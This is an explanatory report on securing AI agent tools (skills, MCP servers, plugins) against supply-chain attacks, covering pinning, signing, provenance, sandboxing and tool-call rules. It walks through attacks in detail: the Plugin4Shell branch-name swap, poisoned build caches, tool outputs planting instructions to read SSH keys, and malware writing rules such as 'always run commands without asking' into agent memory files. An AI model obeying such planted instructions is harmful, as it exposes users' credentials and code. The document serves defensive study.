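A match with known malware is strong enough evidence for a registry to block a skill automatically. Most other alarms are better used to choose which tools people should review. In the illustrative registry of 100,000 tools, 160 of them malicious, reviewers would examine only the 2,149 flagged tools and would find 152 of the malicious ones. That is a good use of their time, even though 93% of the alarms are false. Automatically blocking all the flagged tools would remove 1,997 non-malicious ones.

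Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend holding back any skill with a critical finding until someone has reviewed it. On ClawHub in February, that would have meant 534 reviews. With 500 new submissions a day and the same 13.4% rate, it would mean about 67 reviews a day. That workload is realistic for a funded registry but heavy for volunteers.

Individual developers have less use for a long list of warnings. If most alarms about the tools they install are false, they will probably learn to ignore even the accurate ones. Koc and colleagues cite earlier research in which software engineers routinely ignored alarms from other code scanners. A short explanation would help more than a score. If a scanner reported that the Markdown formatter "sends your documents to an outside server," a developer could compare that with the job they want the tool to do.

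A clean result shows only that the scanner found none of the attacks it can recognise in the versions of the files it received.

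## Can pinning, signing and provenance ensure that the reviewed tool is the one that runs?

A reviewer who approves the Markdown formatter approves particular files, but the developer's laptop may run different ones a week later. Software supply-chain security has several methods for ensuring that the approved files are the ones that run. These methods work well for code on the user's machine, as long as the agent software performs the checks. They offer much less protection when the program runs on someone else's server, and none of them can detect whether the approved files were malicious.

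### Hashes and lockfiles

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 beginning 185f8db3. It is designed to make finding two files with the same hash infeasible. If a reviewer records the hash of the formatter's files, the agent software can recompute it before running them and stop if even one character has changed.

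Pinning fixes an installation to one exact version, ideally by its hash. Programmers usually do this with a lockfile, which lists the version number and hash of every package a project uses, directly or indirectly. A developer who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would not have received the update that sent out copies of users' emails.

Many local MCP servers run without a lockfile. The agent software starts them with npx and a package name. If the name has no version number, npx will generally download the newest release. Adding a version number helps, since npm doesn't let publishers reuse a version number for different code. But this pins only the server's own package. Its dependencies can still change, and an attacker who takes over one of them can reach the machine running the server.

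A hash also has to come from somewhere the attacker can't edit. If the formatter's download page displays the hash next to the file, anyone who breaks into the page can replace both. Pinning also preserves any flaws in the pinned version. A developer who pinned mcp-remote to a version before 0.1.16 would still have the login flaw that JFrog found.

### What can be hashed

How much a hash can cover depends on the kind of tool:

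| Tool | What a hash can cover | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Every file in the folder | Web pages and programs that the instructions refer to |
| Local MCP server | The package and all its dependencies | Anything the server downloads while running |
| Remote MCP server | The names, descriptions and schemas it returns | The program, its results and what it does with the user's data |
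| Plugin | Every file in the package | Linked pages and any remote server it connects to |

A skill's hash has to cover its whole folder. A hash of SKILL.md alone would have missed the change in the Paperclip clones, whose malicious command was in a separate setup guide.

For a remote server, the agent software can only hash what the server sends. Suppose the formatter runs on its author's server, and the agent software stores a hash of the tool's description, "Tidy a Markdown document". The author could start keeping a copy of every document, or put instructions for the agent into the results, without changing that description. The hash would still expose a description that turned malicious after approval, as Deadbugz's did. But it can't show whether the server's behaviour has changed, because the description is only the author's account of a program that the user never receives.

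Some processors can sign a statement of which program they have loaded, so a remote operator could in principle use one to prove which program its server loaded. The statement wouldn't cover the databases and other services that the program uses.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, identifies each commit, or saved state of a project, by a 40-character hash. A plugin marketplace can pin a plugin by listing the hash of the reviewed commit in its catalogue. In September 2026 AIR reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit from git but never checked that they had received it. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

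In three of the four products, AIR found that the attack worked like this:

1. A marketplace reviews a plugin and pins the reviewed commit.
2. Someone who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch, a named line of development, and gives it the pinned hash as its name. The branch contains different code, and the attacker makes it the repository's default.
3. The agent software asks git to check out the hash. Git finds both a branch and a commit that match, and picks the branch.
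4. The agent software installs the attacker's code and reports a successful installation of the pinned commit.

Gemini CLI had a variant of the same problem. It fetched the right commit, then checked it out through FETCH_HEAD, the label git gives to whatever it fetched last. A default branch named FETCH_HEAD could be checked out instead.

Agent software can close the gap by looking at the result of the checkout and stopping unless it matches the pin. As a shell command, the check is one line:

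```sh
test "$(git rev-parse HEAD)" = "$PINNED_COMMIT" || exit 1
```

The inner command prints the hash of the commit git actually checked out. Git computes that hash from the commit's contents and history, so an attacker can't change it by choosing a branch name.

The fix has to be in the agent software, because that is where git turns the hash into files. AIR notes that a marketplace could accept only repositories on hosts that forbid branch names resembling hashes, which in practice means GitHub. That would exclude other hosts the agents officially support and wouldn't help Gemini CLI users.

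The vendors' responses varied. The table gives the position in late September 2026, when the technology site Digital Matters compared the account from AIR with the vendors' own pages:

| Product | Fix | Public notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released in June | The release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | The changelog lists a check on plugin checkouts |
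| GitHub Copilot | None reported | None found |
| Gemini CLI | None planned, because Google is retiring it | Google confirmed this to AIR in August |

GitHub's documentation for Copilot described a pinned plugin as immune to later branch changes. As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE entry and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. A company that decides when to update by reading release notes would have had no reason to update Claude Code quickly.

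AIR calls this a zero-click attack because the software installs the swapped plugin without any action by the user. But the attacker must first control the repository of a plugin that the victim has installed, by writing the plugin, stealing the maintainer's account or acquiring an abandoned project. The "millions of agents" in AIR's headline therefore presumably refers to everyone who uses the four products, not to the number an attacker could reach at once. AIR also wrongly describes Plugin4Shell as the first supply chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem, since GitGuardian had found the Smithery flaw a year earlier. The vulnerability is still serious because it defeated the precaution that careful organisations had taken against rug pulls.

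### Signatures and Sigstore

Every new version of a tool has a new hash, so a pin can't show whether that version is genuine, but a digital signature can. The publisher signs each release with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those files. An attacker who alters the formatter on a download server can't produce a valid signature for the altered copy.

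Traditional signing puts a burden on both sides. Publishers have to keep a private key safe for years, and users have to find out which public key belongs to whom. Sigstore, a free service that Zachary Newman, John Speed Meyers and Santiago Torres-Arias described in a 2022 paper, replaces the long-lived key with a login:

1. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub account.
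2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that links a newly made key to that account and expires within minutes.
3. The publisher's software signs the release and discards the private key.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, which lets others confirm that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

Sigstore leaves no long-lived signing key to steal, and authors who monitor its log can spot signatures they didn't make. But a valid signature provides little assurance on its own, because anyone with an account can get one. The impostor behind postmark-mcp could have signed every release under their own name. The agent software must also check that the signature comes from the right account, and someone has to tell it which account that is. Sigstore also doesn't help if the attacker can log in as the real author.

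### Updates after a stolen key

A signature doesn't expire when a better version comes out. If the author had signed every release of mcp-remote, the signature on a vulnerable release would still be valid. An attacker who controls a download server could present that release as current (a rollback attack) or keep the fixed version from users (a freeze attack).

The Update Framework (TUF) addresses both problems and also limits the damage from a stolen key. Justin Samuel, Nick Mathewson, Justin Cappos and Roger Dingledine set out its design in 2010. Instead of relying on one key, the repository's operators divide the signing among four roles:

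| Role | What its keys sign | What this protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of the files | Altered or substituted files |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current lists | A mixture of old and new lists |
| Timestamp | The latest snapshot, with a short expiry date | Hidden updates |

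Each list has a version number, and the user's software blocks rollback by rejecting any list older than the one it already has. It also rejects an expired timestamp, so an attacker can't hide updates for long without the timestamp key.

The timestamp key signs so often that it has to be on a connected machine, which makes it the easiest key to steal. A thief who has only that key can hide updates but can't add a malicious file. The operators keep the root keys offline and can require several people to sign with them. Someone who steals the targets keys can sign malware until the root holders replace those keys.

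TUF would suit a registry from which users download skills or local servers. It wouldn't have prevented the exposure at Smithery, which ran the servers itself, so an attacker could have changed the running programs without sending users any new file.

### Records of how a package was built

The formatter package that npm distributes may differ from the source code a reviewer reads on GitHub, because the author, or anyone who can publish in the author's name, could add a line before uploading it. Provenance, a signed record of who built a package, from which source and by which process, is meant to link the published package to its source code.

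The in-toto framework, which Santiago Torres-Arias and colleagues presented in 2019, covers the whole chain of software production. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps, such as testing, building and packaging, and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record with the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The user's software then checks that the files leaving one step are the same as those entering the next. The hashes won't match if an attacker swaps a file between building and packaging, but the records will still be valid if an authorised person does something malicious during a step.

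SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades the trustworthiness of the build. At Build Level 2, a hosted service performs the build and signs the provenance. Level 3 adds isolation, so one build can't influence another or reach the keys that sign the provenance. Level 2 is enough to expose many impostors, because an attacker can't get a build service to sign a record naming a repository they don't control.

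An attack in May 2026 showed the difference between the levels. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how attackers published 84 malicious releases across 42 packages from TanStack, which makes JavaScript libraries:

1. One of TanStack's automated jobs ran code from strangers' pull requests with the repository's own privileges. The attackers submitted a pull request with malicious code.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache that the release job also used.
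3. When the release job ran, the planted code took the job's identity token from the machine's memory and published to npm with it.

The worm then spread to more than 170 packages from other publishers. All the TanStack releases had valid provenance that named the correct repository and job. According to SLSA, npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, not Level 3 as several reports said, and a builder that met Level 3 would have blocked the poisoned cache. SLSA is defending its own standard, but the argument is sound because Level 3 explicitly forbids one build from writing to another's cache. In June, GitHub limited the ability of less trusted jobs to change the shared cache.

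Checking the provenance more strictly against the expected builder would not have helped, because the malware came from that builder. However, the jobs that published it failed, because a test caught a problem after the token had been stolen. An alert for any package published by a failed job could have exposed the attack within minutes. Independent parties could also rebuild the package from its source on their own machines. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same files, a tampered release won't match their copy.

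Provenance records are most useful for local MCP servers, which users often install as built packages. A skill usually has no build step, so a commit hash already links the installed files to the reviewed ones. For a remote server, provenance could describe a published package, but the user would still have to trust the operator to run that package.

### Publishing without a stored token

Most of these methods fail if an attacker can publish as the real author, usually by stealing a publishing token. In July 2025, npm introduced trusted publishing, which lets maintainers publish without storing a token. According to npm's documentation, the maintainer registers a repository and the filename of a workflow, which is the script for an automated job. When that workflow runs on GitHub, GitHub issues it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a credential that can publish the package and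 expires within minutes.

GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) states that npm automatically creates provenance for packages released through trusted publishing. It does this only for public packages built from public repositories, and not for builds on the CircleCI build service, so a missing provenance record is not in itself a sign of an attack.

Even with trusted publishing enabled, npm continues to accept ordinary tokens, including stolen ones, unless the maintainer changes a setting. npm's strictest setup disallows tokens and lets the workflow only propose a release, which a maintainer must approve with two-factor authentication. Since September 2026, maintainers can approve a proposed release only after a malware scan, as GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains.

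### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

Trusted publishing depends on npm identifying the right repository, but in 2026 the security company Bloom found that npm could accept the wrong one. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) explains that npm checked only the repository's name. It ignored the permanent number that GitHub gives every repository and includes in the identity token, which stays the same when the owner renames or transfers the repository.

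If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, a stranger could sometimes register the old name, add a workflow with the right filename and publish new versions of the package without stealing anything. Holzbauer and colleagues had found the same weakness in skill directories. On npm, it also undermined the provenance, because the malicious release would have a valid record naming the stranger's repository, at the same address the maintainer had originally registered.

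Bloom carried out the attack on its own package and counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with a combined total of over a million downloads a month. That averages fewer than 700 each, so most were obscure. Adebayo reports that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of them. That package was exposed to takeover but had not necessarily been tampered with, and Bloom doesn't know whether anyone ever exploited the flaw.

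The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds a condition that Zorz omits, which is that the registered repository must never have published a version of the package. npm tied trusted publishing to the permanent number only after the first successful release. Apparently, the maintainers of the exposed packages had set up trusted publishing but not used it.

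Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it three days later. Bloom says that six follow-up messages after 8 July went unanswered. On 2 October GitHub announced that any new arrangement would expire unless the maintainer published with it within 48 hours. The name alone is still enough during that period, but an attacker would have to acquire it within those two days rather than years later.

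npm could have avoided the problem by asking for the permanent number at the start. Its settings for CircleCI already work this way, since npm requires the IDs of the organisation and project there instead of their names.

### What tool registries check

Tool registries use only some of these methods. The official MCP Registry concentrates on verifying names. According to the project's documentation on pkg.go.dev, a publisher can prove control of the GitHub account in a server's name by logging in to it or by publishing from an automated job in one of its repositories. Model Context Protocol's guide for publishers says an npm package must also include the server's registered name in its own files, so that nobody can list a stranger's package as their own server.

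This check would not have excluded the impostor postmark-mcp, because its author controlled the package. The author could have registered it under their own GitHub name, leaving users to notice that the name wasn't Postmark's.

According to Model Context Protocol, a version's entry in the Registry can't change once the publisher has submitted it. For a server on npm, this fixes the package's version number and therefore its code, apart from any dependencies, but for a remote server it fixes only the address. Under Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, a publisher who supplies a server as a single MCPB bundle must state the bundle's SHA-256 hash. The Registry doesn't check that the hash is correct, so the protection depends on whether the software that installs the bundle checks it.

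The project chose this narrow role deliberately. Before the Registry launched, the supply-chain security company Socket quoted one of the Registry's developers as saying that code scanning and measures against tool poisoning would wait for later versions.

Other tool registries make different choices:

| Registry | Check on the publisher | Control over the files |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Control of a GitHub account or web domain | Fixed entry for each version, but no copy of the code |
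| ClawHub | A GitHub account at least a week old | Keeps and scans its own copy |
| skills.sh | The GitHub owner's name is part of the install command | Downloads from the author's repository |
| Claude Code marketplaces | Left to whoever runs the marketplace | The catalogue can pin a commit |

ClawHub's check reveals very little about a publisher, since anyone can open a GitHub account and wait a week. Kapner found no code signing on the Claude Code marketplace, so a user who wants assurance about a plugin's files has to rely on the pinned commit and on a version of the agent software that checks it.

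Gaire and colleagues discuss the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), a proposal to sign tool definitions themselves to counter both impostor tools and rug pulls. The provider signs each version of a tool's definition, and the agent software verifies the signature and asks for approval again when the definition changes. Unlike a stored hash, the signature gives evidence of who wrote the definition. It would expose an imitation of a known company's server if the software already had the company's key. However, the operator of Deadbugz could have signed both the harmless description and the malicious one. Only the new approval request would have alerted the user, and a plain hash is enough to trigger that request.

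### Valid provenance on malicious code

A better build service could have stopped the TanStack attack, but other attackers have given malicious source code to an uncompromised build service.

On 1 June 2026, someone published more than 30 infected packages from Red Hat. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* traces them to a compromised maintainer account, which the attacker used to put a counterfeit release workflow on short-lived branches without touching the protected main branch. npm accepted the releases, and they had valid provenance. The settings for trusted publishing identify a workflow by its repository and filename but not by its branch, so a counterfeit with the right filename passed the check. Maintainers can also require a GitHub environment, which can be set to require a person's approval before the job runs.

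*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security company CloudSEK into an attack involving an MCP server, @dforge-core/dforge-mcp. The attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes on 9 September and could already change the main branch. The attacker edited three lines so that every change to that branch started the release workflow. The first malicious version was broken, but the next, 0.2.21, contained a hidden loader that eventually gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The loader ran when the agent software launched the server, so machines that had only downloaded the package were not infected.

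Version 0.2.21 would have passed npm's signature check. Its provenance record accurately named the attacker's own commit and is still in Sigstore's public log. As CloudSEK put it, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." A developer who pinned the package during the 36 minutes when 0.2.21 was the latest version would have recorded a correct hash of the malicious code. CloudSEK advises treating any lockfile that lists this version as a sign of possible infection.

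Requiring review of source code changes could have made the attack harder. SLSA's newest version includes a Source Track, which records whether a change went through the required review and who was involved. Users could then refuse releases built from unreviewed changes, so an attacker with one stolen account would need a second person's approval. But many agent tools have only one maintainer, so there is no second person to review changes.

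Even a second reviewer doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. The author of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16, built it on an isolated service and published full provenance. The package would have passed every check and still sent its author a copy of each email.

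## How can a tool be held to the authority its task needs?

Some malicious tools will get past every scanner and signature check, and a developer will eventually install one. Suppose the Markdown formatter on the laptop is malicious. The harm it can do depends on what its process can reach and on what the agent does with the text it returns. A sandbox limits what the process can reach, while narrower access tokens, approval prompts and rules on the agent's calls limit what the agent can do in response to the text.

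### A separate account or container

Agent software already runs a local MCP server as a separate process, but *My Credentials, Please* (2026) points out that this alone doesn't stop the server from accessing the developer's files.

If the formatter ran under its own account on the laptop, the operating system would stop it from opening the SSH key, provided that only the developer's account may read that file. The formatter could still use the network and read files that are open to every account.

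A container is stricter. It gives a program its own file system, which holds only what someone has put there. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine. The file system should be read-only apart from named folders, and the server should be able to contact only approved addresses. The formatter needs even less, because it only receives and returns text. With Docker, a common program for running containers, the agent software could start it like this:

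```sh
docker run --rm -i --network none --read-only markdown-formatter
```

This gives the formatter no access to the network or to any of the developer's folders, so it can't open the SSH key or the GitHub token, or send them anywhere itself.

The formatter could still damage the document, for example by changing a command in the installation instructions. It could also plant an instruction in its output telling the agent to read the SSH key, which the agent could do because it runs outside the container.

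Skills are harder to contain because their scripts run in the agent's own shell. The container must therefore enclose the whole agent, along with the source code and credentials it needs for other work, and a malicious script could reach all of those. But the developer can keep their SSH key outside the container, where neither the script nor a misled agent can read it.

### File and network allowlists

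An allowlist names the folders a program may open or the addresses it may contact, and the system blocks everything else. Suppose a different version of the formatter opens files itself to tidy a whole documentation folder. It needs access to only that folder, but if it is malicious, it could still read or alter every document there, including unpublished ones.

Network allowlists are often weaker because one address can serve many purposes. The malicious version of postmark-mcp, for instance, sent its stolen copies through Postmark itself. A coding agent often needs GitHub, where anyone can open an account. A malicious script with that access could upload the company's code to the attacker's repository. To prevent this, the allowlist would have to check the account and repository as well as the address.

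### ShieldNet: monitoring network traffic

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldNet*, criticise sandbox policies because someone must write a correct one for each server in advance, and malware can still do harm within it. Their system looks for signs of an attack in the network traffic while a tool runs:

1. A proxy on the machine intercepts and decrypts the traffic of the agent and its tools.
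2. Software reduces the traffic to a timed list of events, such as looking up a domain name or sending a web request.
3. A small language model, trained on examples, labels the list as harmless or as a particular kind of attack.

To test ShieldNet, Yuan and colleagues built a benchmark called MCPTrojanBench. They added code for 29 kinds of network attack to 139 real MCP servers without changing the tools' descriptions or results. This gave them 24,756 malicious variants to compare with 1,224 harmless tools. They trained ShieldNet on 30 servers and tested it on the other 109.

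| Detector | What it examines | Harmless tools wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ShieldNet | Network traffic | 2.2% | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Network traffic | 26.5% | 78.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Network traffic | 28.4% | 76.2% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Tool descriptions | 0.9% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tool inputs and outputs | 1.2% | 50.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious tools caught and the share of harmless tools passed. A detector that flags everything, or nothing, scores 50%. The scanners and models that were given only descriptions or results scored no better than 50%, because the benchmark left the descriptions and results unchanged.

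On individual tool runs, ShieldNet scored 0.995 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. F1 is less informative here because about 95% of the test cases are malicious, and one detector that flagged every tool scored 0.974. ShieldNet raised false alarms on 0.8% of harmless runs, which would mean about four a day for an agent that makes 500 harmless calls daily. It also made a normal interaction take about 21% longer.

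The attacks in the benchmark ran every time the agent called the tool, so the results don't cover malware that delays its attack. ShieldNet also isn't designed for remote servers or for purely local damage, such as deleting files. It would probably have missed postmark-mcp, which added an extra recipient to an ordinary request sent to the usual address. The formatter needs no network connection, so blocking its access is simpler and safer than monitoring it. ShieldNet is more useful for tools that must go online, although its proxy can read every password and token that passes through it.

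### Tokens for one service and a short time

The formatter doesn't need a token, but the agent needs one for its work on GitHub. If the developer replaced the broad token on the laptop with a short-lived one that can only read a single repository, a thief who stole the new token couldn't use it to add malware to the company's code. But the thief might need less than a minute to copy that repository, so the token could expire too late to prevent it.

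An agent can also keep permissions after finishing the task that required them. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorizing each call and maintaining least privilege for as long as a grant lasts. Suppose the developer gives the agent write access on Monday to fix one file. If the formatter returns a planted instruction on Friday, the agent can still change the code, and a permission check would find nothing wrong.

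### What the July 2026 MCP specification requires

The MCP specification covers many of these matters, but often only as recommendations. In the 28 July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Remote servers that support it should follow the specification's login procedure. Local servers should instead take credentials from their environment, the settings passed to a program when it starts. The login and token rules therefore don't apply to a formatter running locally.

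| Subject | Required where authorization is in use | Recommended only |
|---|---|---|
| The token's audience | The agent software names the server, and the server rejects tokens meant for others | |
| The login service's identity | The agent software checks the identity if the response includes it | Login services include their identity in the response |
| Stored client credentials | The agent software never reuses them with another login service | |
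| Scope | The server recognises that a broad scope can include a narrower one | The agent software requests only what it needs |
| Token lifetime | The login service replaces refresh tokens after use for programs that can't keep a secret | Access tokens are short-lived |

Human approval of tool calls and sandboxes for local servers also remain recommendations.

The audience rules have required agent software to name the server since June 2025, though implementers still often leave this out, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login services. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the identity check among the July additions, along with the rule against reusing credentials, which prohibits the mistake that the official Python kit could make before its September fix.

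The July revision also discourages automatic registration, one of the conditions for the attack that reuses an old consent. Agent software should now identify itself with a web address that it controls. But automatic registration remains available for compatibility, and the Model Context Protocol's maintainers have promised to keep deprecated features for at least twelve months.

Scopes are largely up to the implementer. A server should specify which scopes a request needs. If it doesn't, the agent software requests every scope on the server's published list. The Model Context Protocol guidance defends this because general-purpose software can't determine which scopes it needs, and the user can still refuse. If a server publishes every scope it offers, which the same guidance calls a common mistake, the resulting token can be very broad.

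When a later operation needs more access, the software requests a new token with the old scopes and the new ones. This saves the user from repeated logins, but the procedure has no step for dropping scopes the agent no longer needs.

The revision also removed sessions, which let a server remember a client from one call to the next. A server can now give the model a handle instead, such as the ID of a shopping cart, and the model includes it in later calls. Kale warns that an attacker could use planted text to obtain a handle and then use that handle as a credential. The guidance forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, but a server without a login has no identity to check, so anyone with the handle can use it. For these servers, Model Context Protocol recommends handles that expire and are hard to guess.

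### Approval prompts

Approval prompts can't stop a tool that acts before the agent calls it, as MIOU's servers did. They help more when the tool has to act through the agent, for example by returning an instruction to read the SSH key. But the agent software may not show a prompt when it should. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most agent software doesn't prompt for approval again when a tool's description changes.

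People also stop reading prompts. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. A prompt about one specific action may be easier to understand than the installation screens in that study. But a coding agent can produce dozens of prompts in an afternoon, far more than most people see from installing apps. Software engineers' habit of ignoring code scanner alarms suggests that this repetition would make the problem worse.

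Agent software can prompt the user less often by letting the agent work freely inside a sandbox and asking only when the agent needs something outside it. Each prompt can then show the exact file, recipient or amount. This would help with the SSH key, since a single request to open it would stand out more than the twentieth request of the day to open a file.

### Rules on combining tools

Even if every tool has only the access it needs, an agent may be able to combine tools to steal data. In a March post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) argues that the risk depends on the whole set of tools in a session. The post quotes a proposal to label each tool according to whether it reads private data, takes in untrusted content or can send data out. Under this proposal, the agent software would never allow all three capabilities in a run that had already taken in untrusted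 text.

On the developer's laptop, the agent could use the formatter and then read private code, but it could not email anything afterwards. This would prevent the three-step theft that Zhao and colleagues demonstrated, but it wouldn't stop a planted instruction to delete the code, because deletion doesn't require sending anything out.

Someone other than the tool's author has to supply the labels, because the author could label a malicious tool as harmless. The specification already requires agent software to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

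### SEAGENT

Ji and colleagues built SEAGENT to enforce such rules through mandatory access control, which means the operator sets them and the model can't override them.

1. The operator labels each tool with five attributes. Three describe the action: what it affects, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive it is. The other two describe the result: whether it contains personal data, and whether the agent can trust it. Databases and other agents get labels too.
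2. During a task, SEAGENT records how information moves between the user, agents, tools and databases.
3. Before each tool call, it compares this record with the rules, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. If no rule matches, it allows the call.

One SEAGENT rule blocks sensitive writes and commands after unfiltered text from outside has reached the agent. For example, if an instruction in a text message leads an agent to uninstall an app, SEAGENT can trace that request to the message and block the uninstall. Another rule stops the agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data.

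| Measure | Without SEAGENT | With SEAGENT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0% |
| Harmless tasks wrongly flagged, one or two tools | | 0% |
| Harmless tasks wrongly flagged, three or more tools | | 5.13% |
| Average time to check the rules | | 3–6 milliseconds |

The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents on banking, travel and office tasks that contain planted instructions. The false-alarm figures come from a different benchmark, API-Bank, so they don't show how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the rules would block. This gap matters because an agent often has to act on outside text, for example when it pays an invoice.

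The 5.13% false alarm rate comes from two tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this could also let a planted instruction through.

The formatter has the same problem. If the developer labels its output as unfiltered outside text, SEAGENT may stop the agent from saving the tidied document. If the developer labels it as trusted, SEAGENT will not guard against an instruction planted in it. The developer could rate saving documentation as a low-sensitivity action, but the formatter could then make the agent overwrite other documents.

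SEAGENT also clears the agent's context after each user request and uses another model to retrieve what the next request needs. This feature lowered average accuracy on API-Bank from 73.0% to 68.3%, and accuracy on two-tool tasks from 74.4% to 50.0%. Tasks that had taken under two seconds took three to six seconds. In longer multi-agent tests, the feature reduced the amount of text the models processed and had little effect on speed.

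If the formatter's process opened the SSH key itself, SEAGENT would have no call to block. It therefore works best alongside a container.

### MiniScope and causal gating

SEAGENT checks a call after the model proposes it. Two other systems are designed to avoid giving the agent unnecessary authority in the first place.

MiniScope limits the agent's permissions. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it works out which OAuth scopes include others, as permission to read and write includes permission to read. It then assigns penalties to the remaining choices and uses integer programming, an optimisation method, to choose between them.

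There may be no single smallest permission that is enough for a task. Suppose an agent could do a task with permission to read either every file in one folder or every Markdown file on the account. Neither permission includes the other, so the choice depends on the weight someone has assigned to each. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope's paper doesn't discuss whether its solution is unique.

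In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) limit which tools the model can see. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, reveals a risky tool only when the task needs it and a trusted source has authorized its use. An agent summarizing an email would not see the tools for sending or deleting email. If the user later asks for a reply, the sending tool appears once the user confirms the recipient.

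When there are several ways to complete a task, the method chooses the one with the lowest score:

number of steps + *λ* × total risk

A low-risk tool has a risk of 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. *λ* defaults to 2, so using a high-risk tool adds as much to the score as eight extra steps.

Iyer and Babu tested this method on their own benchmark with seven hosted models. The method prevented attackers' text from triggering high-risk tools that nobody had authorized, and agents could still complete tasks that legitimately needed such tools. It failed when attackers could forge the authorization through their text, for example if the software marked a recipient as confirmed based on the text of an email. The method also doesn't check the values in a call, so a misled agent could use an authorized email tool to write to the wrong person. A control like ScopeGate could prevent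 this.

For a formatting job, MiniScope could withhold access to GitHub and email, and causal gating could hide the tools that use them. An attacker who planted an instruction could then do much less with it. Neither method restricts what the formatter's own process does.

### The costs of limiting authority

Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should judge least privilege by the actions it wrongly refuses, the delays it causes and the burden it puts on users, as well as by the attacks it prevents. The field has no agreed way to measure these, so published results are hard to compare.

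Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. For SEAGENT's two attack benchmarks, people corrected labels suggested by a language model for 80 tools in one and 74 in the other. Even Iyer and Babu's two expert annotators disagreed over whether creating an email draft was low or medium risk. They settled such cases by choosing the higher rating, which is safer but requires more authorizations.

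Simple rules can also contain mistakes. Mellafe Zuvic found that an early version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value in many programming languages. The program checked whether the amount was above the limit, and that comparison is always false for this value. The corrected version requires a real number within the permitted range.

If the rules block too much legitimate work, people will look for ways around them. SEAGENT's prompts let users always allow a pattern, which adds a permanent exception. A developer who chooses this option to finish one urgent job may also allow a later attack that follows the same pattern.

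Some tools can't do their job without broad access. A backup program has to read nearly every file, and an email assistant has to read private messages, take in text from strangers and send replies. A strict rule against combining those three abilities would keep the assistant from doing its job. The developer could have the assistant write drafts and require the user to approve each one before it is sent, but that takes the user's time. The developer could instead let the assistant reply only to existing contacts, but a planted instruction could still make it send private information to the wrong contact.

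## What must be done after a malicious tool has run?

If the malicious Markdown formatter has already run on the developer's laptop, uninstalling it removes little beyond its own files. Anything it wrote in other folders stays there, and the attacker still has any credentials it copied. Some malware also does more damage when someone starts to clean up, so the order of the cleanup steps matters.

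### Where a compromise survives

Many agents load files of standing instructions and notes in every session. OpenClaw's include SOUL.md for the agent's personality, AGENTS.md for its rules and MEMORY.md for things to remember. If a tool adds a line to one of these files, that line can keep influencing the agent after the user deletes the tool. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes a skill named devinism whose installer added text to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. Its publisher presented it as a harmless experiment in spreading ideas between agents, but an attacker could use the same method to add a rule such as "always run commands without asking".

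Criminals also seem to have tampered with agents' memory files. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from a non-profit software security foundation, reports that ClawHavoc's skills wrote malicious instructions into MEMORY.md and SOUL.md. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy*, an article by a security company, recommends inspecting memory files by hand after an incident, because antivirus software has little to detect in plain text.

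Start-up hooks and editor task files can run the malware again. According to Microsoft, a worm from the Shai-Hulud family infected more than 400 npm packages in August 2026. It could also use stolen GitHub credentials to add configuration files for Claude and Visual Studio Code to its victims' repositories. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) explains that one file ran the malware when a Claude Code session started, and another ran it when someone opened the folder in the editor. A security researcher who copied the repository to investigate could therefore infect their own machine without installing anything.

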